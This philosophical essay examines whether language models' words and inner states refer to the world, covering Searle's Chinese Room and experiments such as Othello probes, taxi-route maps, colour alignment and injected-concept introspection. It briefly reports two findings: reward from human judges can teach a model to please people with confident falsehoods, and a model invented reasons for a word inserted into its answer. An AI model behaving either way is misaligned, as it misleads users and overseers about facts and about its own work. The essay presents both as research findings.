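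In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed another notion of function, one that doesn't depend on history. He defined a part's function as what it contributes to something the whole system can do. Swampman's heart has this kind of function from the moment he exists, because it circulates his blood. The notion suits researchers who look inside neural networks, since they usually want to know what a part contributes to the network's present performance. Its weakness is that the investigator chooses which ability to explain, so making a thumping noise could also count as a function of the heart.

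### Words with a history

Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you a message with the same words. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a language model is more like the ants or like Luke.

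Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has read one short sentence about him, which was wrong, and his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen ask us to imagine that everyone at the time called both men Georg Kreisel and that the names we use came later. Luke's message would still be about Peano, because he got the word from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

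They add two cases from Putnam. On Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there who know no chemistry have the same beliefs about "water" as people here once had, yet their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. In the other case, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. She still says something false, because she defers to experts on which trees the word refers to.

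If a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and then prints that Peano proved the theorem, its word "Peano" has the same history as Luke's. This answers the permutation argument, at least for the words, because no chain of use leads from "Peano" to the object that a permuted interpretation assigns to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer, because the model would have to belong to the right linguistic community, which they find plausible but not certain. Membership might require the ability to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but relations between words are what models learn best. Referring to Peano might also require intending to refer to him. If this means intending to talk about whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke fails the test too. Saul Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, required only that a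 person who picks up a name intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to use the name for his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he isn't talking about the emperor.

It is hard to show that a model has even Kripke's weaker intention. But the words on a printed calendar refer even though the calendar has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, so their argument could succeed even if a model is related to its words only as a calendar is. According to Kim, the philosopher Emma Borg made a similar distinction in 2025. She argued that a model's output has genuine meaning because it defers to an existing practice of communication, but that this is different from original intentionality.

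Newly coined names test this position. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that most new sentences from a model only pass on content that people created, since new combinations of old words can inherit the meanings of those words. But a model can also coin a name for a new thing, and no earlier writer's use connects that name with that thing. One explanation of how the name refers is that the model intends it to.

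Suppose Mira describes a crack in her wall and a model suggests calling it Marlow. This case is easy to explain, because her description picks out the crack and she can adopt the name, much as the detective's description picked out Jack the Ripper. It is harder if a model in a robot finds a crack that nobody knows about and records it as Marlow. But the record might still identify it as "the crack behind the boiler", using words that already refer. A name that rested only on the robot's camera would be much better evidence that the system had made the connection itself. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can easily explain new names by beliefs and intentions, because they, like Dennett, ascribe such states wherever those states explain behaviour well. They add that this explanation need not involve consciousness.

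Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in what they attribute to models. In 2021 they argued that models' words refer. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, they also argued that the usual externalist accounts are too centred on humans and need changing. *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that advanced models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen and Dever start from behaviour that everyone describes in ordinary terms, such as answering a question. They argue that answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and so on through the other mental states. They regard this behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as a definition of one, and they leave consciousness out.

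A critic will resist the first step. A system that answers a question in the full sense does know something, but people also speak loosely, as when they say that a calendar "tells" them the date. Cappelen and Dever deny that talk of models answering is loose in this way, and their denial has some force because models, unlike calendars, can handle follow-up questions. Still, a critic of the systems reply could say that the Chinese Room answers questions only in a loose sense, and the dispute there was about whether to take its answers at face value.

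### What training does to inner states

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks how a model's internal vectors, and the outputs they lead to, could be about things in the world. The calendar example showed that these are two separate questions. Nerve cells in the brain's visual areas are the reverse case, since they represent edges without producing words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of what could make a network's vectors about the world. They argue that linking a word to an image inside the system won't solve the problem, because the image also needs something to make it about the world. They look instead for inner states that carry information about something and have the function of carrying it, as theories of content in Dretske's and Millikan's tradition require.

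The first is easy to find. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because information about it reached them through other people. Text likewise carries information about the world to a model, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the model as one more link in the chain that transmits this information.

It is harder to show that a model's inner states have the function of tracking the world, since its immediate task in training is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Their main argument is about later training. Suppose developers collect pairs of answers, judges mark the more truthful one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to make such answers more probable. This strengthens inner states that help the network get facts about the world right. If one of these states tracks whether Peano proved the theorem,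 doing so becomes its function, and the state misrepresents when it gets this wrong.

Their second, more cautious argument is that predicting text can have a similar effect. People write about rain in countless ways, including "It is pouring", "take an umbrella" and "rain stopped play". A network with one inner state for rain can use it to predict all of these, which takes less capacity than memorising each. They expect this to work only in limited domains.

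The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training could make the difference between intentionality and none, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply convincingly that being impressive is different from having content, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none. A bigger worry is that judges can reward only what *seems* true to them, so the network's states may have the function of tracking what judges will accept rather than what is true. This is the frog's problem again, and here the two differ in practice, because a model can learn to please people with confident falsehoods. That is less likely when rewards depend on a result, such as whether a piece of code runs.

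Developers decide what counts as a good answer, but they don't assign a meaning to any activation, and they usually have no idea which activations will come to matter. Jafarov's distinction between two senses of "derive" therefore applies to the objection that such functions are only borrowed because developers chose what to reward. In this respect, a thermostat is more like Mira's note than a trained network is, because an engineer picked the thermostat's metal strip to track temperature.

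Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a version of Swampman called "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting numbers happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. It gives the same answers as the trained model, but on their view its states aren't about anything until further training gives them a function. They also consider a network that was trained only to predict text but ends up, by luck, with the numbers of a model that went through both stages of training. That network would have only the content that comes from prediction.

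Swamp LLM raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière's position. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding, and Swamp LLM would be. So the content makes no difference to how the network works out an answer. It helps explain why the network has the weights it has. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether models' states refer, but it offers little to someone who hoped that understanding would explain good answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that their argument shows any understanding.

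Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that stating these conditions adds another concept about grounding without providing grounding itself. Lewis's reply to Putnam also answers this objection, because a state can meet the conditions whether or not anyone has stated them.

### From pixels to motors

Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that, since 2023, more language models have become multimodal, meaning they take in images or sound as well as text, and developers more often build them into systems that use tools. A camera gives a multimodal model one number for the brightness of each pixel, or three for a colour image. For example, a patch of four pixels might have the values 200 and 180 in the top row and 40 and 20 below. The network multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results.

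1. With the weights 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, the sum is 2 + 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.2. It is large because the top row is much brighter than the bottom one, as it would be at a horizontal edge.
2. With the weights 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, the sum is 2 − 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is small because left and right hardly differ.

The patch has become the list (3.2, 0.4). A real network uses bigger patches, much longer lists and many more layers, and it converts the results into lists of the same length as those it uses for words. The 2025 technical report on Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, with each block of four patches merged into one list, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 lists. The language network then processes these along with the lists for the question "What is in this picture?" Searle's man could do all of this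 on paper without knowing that he was dealing with a picture.

Robot-control models also turn their output into movement. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and the open-source OpenVLA (2024) divide the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps and treat each step as a token. If a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right, step 0 moves it 5 centimetres left, step 255 moves it 5 centimetres right, and step 200 moves it about 2.8 centimetres right. The camera then takes another picture, and the model outputs the next movement.

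Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for content. In their view, content depends on what training selected for.

| System | What happens in training | Content of its inner states, on their view |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | it learns to match images with captions | doubtful |
| Flamingo (2022) | it learns to connect images with a language model that stays fixed | whatever the language model already had |
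| SayCan (2022) | the language model directs a robot but doesn't learn from the results | whatever the language model already had |
| RT-2, OpenVLA | a model trained on text and images learns to control a robot | what the model already had, and plausibly more |

Their doubt about CLIP seems inconsistent with their argument about predicting text. One inner state for dogs would help match many dog pictures with many captions, just as one state for rain helps predict many sentences. If compression can give a state its function in one case, it should be able to in the other.

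They may also give RT-2 and OpenVLA too much credit. Those models learned mostly by copying recorded demonstrations, so their immediate task was to predict what a human operator had done, and success in the physical world mattered only because the operators had usually succeeded. In this respect they are closer to text models, even though they control robots. By contrast, in November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a control model that it had trained further on its robots' own attempts at jobs such as making espresso, taking into account whether the attempts succeeded. If a state survives such training because it helped the robot grip a cup, then on Millikan's theory it has content about cups, or at least about graspable things, regardless of any judge's opinion.

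### Could a robot's state be a presentation?

A robot might follow a rolling red ball with its camera and pick it up while a state inside it varies with the ball's position. Even if this state is about the ball, it might still be a mere representation, because beliefs and sentences are also about things.

On Searle's theory, a presentation is a conscious experience in which the ball seems to be there, now, and to be causing that very experience. The robot's state has several of the features he listed. The ball controls it from moment to moment, and it specifies a position more exactly than "on the left" does. But Searle derived those features from the experience of being acted on by an object, so if the robot has no experience, its state is not a presentation despite having them. A model that describes an uploaded photograph is even further from having a presentation, since it receives the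 same numbers whether someone took the picture this morning or ten years ago. De Sá Pereira's account is less demanding than Searle's because it drops the causal clause, but it is also about experiences.

Naive realists hold that the ball has to be part of the experience, so no inner state could be a presentation by itself, in the robot or in Mira. If engineers played the robot a recording, its network would go through identical steps. Mira's hallucinations raise the same problem, so this doesn't count against the robot in particular. Naive realists need to know whether the ball appears to the robot or merely acts on it, as it acts on the lens. Alston thinks appearing can't be analysed further, so on his theory we can't find out from the robot's design.

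A functional theory would define presentation by what the state does. It might require that the present scene keeps the state up to date, that the system acts on it without first inferring it from other information, and that the system can't revise it at will. The state should also let the system single out *that* ball, which Chalmers's pure thinker could not do. The robot could meet all these conditions. Some robots also predict what their cameras will show next, in order to plan, and a predicted ball may produce much the same numbers as a real one. The difference would then lie in how the rest of the system uses them. If the camera's ball takes priority over the predicted one, and the arm moves towards it, the robot has a state that works as seeing does for Mira. On this theory a presentation needs nothing more, but Searle would say that we had so far described only the robot's behaviour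 and wiring.

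## What do experiments on language models show about content?

The robot's engineers gave it a camera so that one of its states would vary with the position of the ball. Nobody designs a language model's inner states that way, so researchers have to find out by experiment what those states vary with and what they do. Their experiments use four main methods, each with a weakness.

### Four ways to look for content

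Suppose researchers want to know whether a tiny network has a state for rain. They run it on sentences about the weather and record its activations, a pair of numbers for each sentence. Sentences about wet weather produce (3, 1) and (2, 0), while those about dry weather produce (1, 2) and (0, 3). Subtracting the second number from the first gives a positive result for the wet sentences and a negative one for the dry. A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact off activations in this way. If a new sentence produces (4, 1), the result is 3, so the probe classifies it as wet.

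A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about rain, but the network may not use it. Muddy boots likewise carry information about rain that only an observer, such as a detective, uses. A complicated probe might also do most of the inferring itself, as someone with the original sentences could.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information through an intervention, which means changing the activation and observing the output. Adding (−3, 3) to (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which the probe classifies as dry. If the network now gives "sunny" a higher probability than "raining", the numbers the probe uses also affect the network's output. An intervention can mislead, because the edited activation may be unlike any that the network produces on its own, and the network may usually reach the same answer through a different computation.

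The third method compares similarity structures by checking whether the items one model treats as similar are also treated as similar by another model or by people. The result depends on how researchers measure similarity and how exact a match they require. The fourth method tests whether a model uses a concept consistently, for example by asking it to define rhyme and then to write a rhyming line. This method needs no access to activations, but it reveals only behaviour, which Searle's critics and defenders interpret differently.

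### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to continue lists of moves such as "C5". The network had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs.

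Li and colleagues trained one copy on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on the random games. To rule out memorisation, they trained a further copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

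Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which does little more than multiply the activations by weights and add up the results, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares. A probe with one more layer was wrong about only 1.7%. The same type of probe was wrong about more than 25% of the squares on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network wasn't due to the probe alone.

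The interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe gave a different state for one square, which changed the set of legal moves. They then counted the illegal moves among the network's top choices and the legal moves it left out, judging both by the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 such errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59, and the network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards because they never occur in play.

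In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. The network's activations instead mark whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc's category changes from one turn to the next. Linear probes trained on this distinction correctly classified 99.6% of the squares, compared with 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

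The two descriptions carry the same information about the board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But a simple probe finds one easily and can barely find the other. Researchers who fail to find a state may therefore only have described it in terms that don't match how the network encodes it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board state in the network's activations doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its activations give the whole board correctly. It may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the board state in the activations still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it seems to use more than one method.

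The basic result has held up in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports on seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models' features could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. Some evidence also comes from ordinary text. Kim reports that in 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe can read the geographical coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama 2 models trained only on text.

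Experiments on the Othello network show that it has a board-like structure and uses it to choose moves, but that structure doesn't settle which squares the network's states refer to. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C5 with E3 and D6 with F4, and it turns any legal game into another legal game. If the programmers had used every square's name for its mirror image, the random games would have had exactly the same statistics, and the network would have learned the same things, even though "C5" would have referred to a different square. This is a small, real case of the permutation argument. The researchers avoid the problem because they already know which square each name refers to.

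### Good directions from a bad map

A system can almost always make legal moves without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking the legality of one move at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the program tracks the state of the game.

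Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognize which continuations are possible after one but not the other. They applied the tests to networks trained on routes between places where real taxi rides in Manhattan began and ended. Each route was a list of directions such as "east" and "north". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from slightly altered versions of them, and a third from random routes.

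The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all their turns were possible, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two routes to the same place alike. The network trained on random routes scored only 0.50 on that test, though it was very good at telling different places apart.

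When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by this network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then added random errors to correct directions, as often as the network made mistakes, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors therefore don't fully explain the network's bad map.

The bad map mattered in practice. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. When each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a valid route only 8% of the time. The network trained on random wanderings still did so every time, despite its strange map.

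Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello networks. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests, while the one trained on random games did well. This supports the claim that the second network tracks the board, and it shows how strongly the result depends on the training games. Expert players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a network can learn to imitate them without learning how the rest of the game works.

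They found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats when the clues settled the answer, but scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current models. But they do show that a system can answer correctly even when, judged by this test, its internal tracking of the clues is incoherent.

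### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn such a law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little more on examples of the force acting on a planet. If the network already relied on something like Newton's law, it should have learned to predict the force quickly.

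The network predicted the forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force didn't depend on distance. They concluded that the network behaves as if it had collected separate rules of thumb. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up paper, the original experiment left the reason for the failure unclear. The network's design may be part of the reason, since Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity.

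In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its answer often had exactly the same legal moves as the right board. When the networks learned new tasks, they also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. Perhaps the networks' states track which moves are legal, and track the board only as far as that requires.

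The network raises the same problem as the frog, since its states could be about discs or about legal moves. Li and colleagues' interventions suggest that they are about discs, because editing the state of a single square changed the network's predicted moves correctly, even on boards that could not occur in a real game. These interventions test what the network does with its present activations, while Vafa and colleagues test what it carries over to a new task. A network could do well on the first test and poorly on the second, just as a person might use a street map competently and still be slow to learn to calculate the area of each block.

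### Matching colours without their names

Researchers who compare similarity structures usually know in advance which items correspond. They check whether a model puts red near orange, as people do, and calculate a correlation. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a harder test, in which a computer had to work out which items correspond from the similarities alone.

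Suppose, for example, that people rate the difference between red and orange as 1, between red and blue as 5, and between orange and blue as 6. A model then rates three unnamed items, putting X and Y 6 apart, X and Z 1 apart, and Y and Z 5 apart. The two sets of ratings match only if X is orange, Y is blue and Z is red. If people had rated both red and orange as 5 away from blue, the ratings could not have distinguished red from orange.

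Kawakita and colleagues did this with 93 colours. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs of colours given as hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
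| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| A standard colour formula (LAB) | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours. The correlations for GPT-4 and the LAB formula are close, but only GPT-4's ratings let the computer identify nearly every colour. A correlation can therefore be high even when individual items match poorly. GPT-4 also didn't succeed simply by applying the colour formula.

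The experiment has several limits. A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue a colour contains, so the models received much more information than a name would give. GPT-4's developers had also trained it on images, so Kawakita and colleagues can't attribute the match to text alone. They compared the models' printed ratings because they had no access to GPT-4's activations, and they say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colour internally as people do.

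A match in ratings can't measure whether someone sees or thinks about colours. People with red-green colour blindness do both, yet their ratings match those of other people far less well than GPT-4's do (last row of the table), so a close match in structure can't be necessary for content. It isn't clearly sufficient either, because the researchers had to choose which relation to compare, and the match alone shows only that two sets of numbers have the same pattern.

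### Do all models learn the same structure?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when they learned from different kinds of data. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the idea is that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that better models come closer to its statistical structure. If that is right, a model trained only on text could learn much the same structure as one trained on pictures.

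One test uses pairs of photographs and captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten other photographs that a vision model places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If four of those captions belong to those photographs, the score is 0.4.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, defended a stronger version of the hypothesis for models of text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole passage. Two models' embeddings of the same passage usually look unrelated, because nothing makes the first number in one list correspond to the first in the other. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two such models, using one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other's embeddings of a million different passages.

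Their translator had to meet three main requirements. Its output had to be hard to distinguish from the target model's real embeddings. Translating an embedding into the target model's space and back had to return roughly the original. Passages whose embeddings were close together before translation had to stay close afterwards.

They then tested the translator on new passages by finding the genuine embedding nearest to each translated one among 8,192 candidates. The nearest one belonged to the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The rate ranged from 0% to 72% when they translated to or from CLIP, the model that learned to match images with captions, and from 1% to 100% on medical records, which are very different from the encyclopaedia text the translator had learned from. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several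 attempts.

The results for text are impressive because shared structure alone was enough to align two models that had no passages in common. But all the passages came from the same collection, and all the models had learned from human writing. The shared structure may therefore be that of what people write, which overlaps with the structure of the world but differs from it.

Kim draws a more ambitious conclusion from the agreement between vision and language models. Since the models differ in their data and design, Kim argues, they have only the world in common, so the world must explain their agreement. But people are a second common factor. They chose what to photograph, wrote the captions, and decided which things were worth telling apart. A language model and a vision model might both separate dogs from wolves partly because people treat the two animals so differently.

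Later tests have weakened the claim of convergence itself. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that bigger models can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing the real scores with those for shuffled data, most of the trend towards similarity in overall arrangement disappeared. Bigger models were still more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

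*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse between images and text. The original study used only 1,024 pairs. In a set that small, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be the few other dogs, whatever their breed or pose. With many more pairs, a model could find other terriers in the same pose, but the agreement falls sharply unless researchers count proportionally more neighbours. Better language models and more detailed captions didn't produce a finer match.

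*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the test. It also proves, for one simple type of network, that the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one training run to the next. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that convergence doesn't establish what the shared states represent. Two models might agree because both track dogs, or because both track something that usually accompanies dogs. This is the disjunction problem, and a second model with the same ambiguity doesn't solve it.

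### What text leaves out

Whole-model comparisons can hide differences between kinds of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences. It used existing surveys in which thousands of people had rated words on many scales, and had language models rate about 4,400 words on the same scales. Some scales had little to do with the senses or the body, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a sense such as smell, or use a particular part of the body to act on it.

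The models' ratings agreed best with people's on the first kind of scale, less well on the sensory scales, and least on the scales about action. Models also trained on images agreed better with people on the scales related to vision. This suggests that images provide something that text conveys poorly, but the models with and without image training also differed in other ways, so images may not explain the improvement.

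The decline in agreement with human ratings from feelings to actions fits Chalmers's view that a thinker without senses could possess some concepts fully and others only in part. But agreeing with human ratings is different from having a concept. Someone who has never had a sense of smell would presumably rate words for smells unusually, yet she would still be thinking about flowers. A model could also copy the average person's ratings from discussions of perfume without having the concepts.

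### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers infer from a few good exam answers that a student understands a concept. This inference works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the inference is unsafe for a system that goes wrong in ways no person would. They named this false appearance of understanding after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

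In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize the failed rhyme would normally be able to choose a word that rhymed.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and about as often when asked to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. This is a failure score of 55% on the researchers' scale, where guessing scores 100%.

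These failures are good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked the concept entirely, because composing a line with a particular rhyme is harder than judging whether a line rhymes, and a system that processes tokens has only indirect information about how words sound. The tested models are also well over a year old. If newer models passed every test, the evidence of inconsistency would be gone, but Searle's argument would be unaffected, since the room in his story would pass them too.

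### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

ChatGPT's answers about the Chinese Room were no evidence either way about whether it understood. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to check some of a model's reports about itself. He identified the pattern of activation that goes with a particular concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

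At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. In some successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for that word to the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and to invent a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

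Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable, and the model failed in most trials even at the best setting. The injections are also artificial, and he had told the model that they might occur. A successful report shows that something in the network detects an unusual activation and connects it with the right word. It doesn't show that the network experiences anything when this happens, and Lindsey doesn't claim otherwise.

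### What the experiments mean for Searle

The significance of each result depends on what gives a state its content. The theories disagree even about the clearest successes and failures.

| Result | If content is a matter of structure | If content depends on causes and functions |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the Othello board changes the moves | the network has content about a board, or anything with the same structure | the state does a job in choosing moves; its training helps decide what it is about |
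| Taxi networks follow good routes from a bad map | their content is at best fragmentary | some states may still track streets, but unreliably |
| GPT-4's colour ratings match people's | GPT-4 shares much of the content of people's colour judgements | little, until we know what produced the ratings |
| Translators align different models' embeddings | the models share content about texts | shared content is likely only if the states have similar causes or uses |
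| A model reports an injected concept | little, since the test concerns an effect | one state tracks another inside the model |

The Othello case is awkward for a causal theory because a program generated the 20 million random games by updating its own record of an imaginary position. There were no players and no board. If the network's states are about whatever caused its training data, they are about that program's states. A theorist could answer that they are about Othello positions, which exist wherever someone or something applies the rules, but then causes alone don't determine the content.

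The man in the room could run the Othello network by hand without ever learning that there is a board. Yet a researcher who knew the right probe could read the position from his worksheets. If she secretly changed a few of his numbers, he would hand back moves that suited a different position. His worksheets would therefore contain a usable record of the board, even though he knew nothing about it.

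This casts doubt on Searle's claim that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The Othello network's states record much more than which symbol follows which, whether or not anyone reads them. But Searle can accept that running a program creates rich structure with real effects, and still deny that this is enough for the structure to mean anything to the system.

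The failures don't support Searle's argument either, because he claims that running even a perfect program isn't enough for understanding. A network with an impossible map of Manhattan may be the wrong program. His opponents can say that a network with a coherent map would understand the city's layout, and the taxi-route experiments give them no reason to change their minds.

If content requires consciousness, none of these methods tests directly for content. Probes, interventions, comparisons of structure and tests of how a system uses its concepts could all give the same results in a system that experiences nothing. Even if a model detected every injected concept, we would still have to decide whether it had experienced anything or whether one set of numbers had only affected another.

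## Does genuine content require consciousness?

The man in the Chinese Room sees the characters and feels the paper, so a general lack of consciousness can't explain why he doesn't understand Chinese. Yet Searle came to treat the absence of consciousness as the main reason programs can't think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers pointed out in 1996 that Searle's later writings make consciousness the central issue, because they treat it as a requirement for intentionality.

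Searle's connection principle holds that a state has content of its own only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. He argued for it in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and at greater length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). If he is right, a program could have any structure and any causal links with the world and still be about nothing.

### The sleeper and the glass of water

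Mira can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because she has never heard of hydrogen. Water and H₂O are the same stuff, but her desire represents it only as water. Searle calls the way an intentional state represents its object the state's aspectual shape, and he thinks every intentional state has one. The ancient Greeks' thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus differed in aspectual shape, although both were about Venus.

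He then asks what gives an aspect to a state that nobody is conscious of. Applied to Mira, his argument has seven steps.

1. Some states really are about things, while others only seem to be when people describe them figuratively. We can say that a stream looks for the easiest way downhill, but it isn't looking for anything.
2. Unconscious states can be of the first kind. While Mira is in a dreamless sleep, it is literally true that she believes Denver is the capital of Colorado.
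3. Every state that really is about something, conscious or not, presents it under an aspect.
4. No facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, amount to a state's having one aspect and not another.
5. While Mira sleeps, her belief consists of nothing but facts about neurons.
6. So her belief can keep its aspect only in the sense that it is a possible conscious thought.
7. What exists while she sleeps is therefore a feature of her brain that can cause conscious thoughts with that aspect, even if injury or repression prevents it from doing so.

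Searle compares a sleeping person's belief to poison, which we call poison because of what it would do to someone who drank it. He concludes that there are no "deep" unconscious mental states, meaning states that could not even in principle become conscious. On this view, many of the unconscious rules that cognitive scientists use to explain vision and language do not count as mental. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubted that many cognitive scientists cared whether they did.

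### Do neurons leave the aspect open?

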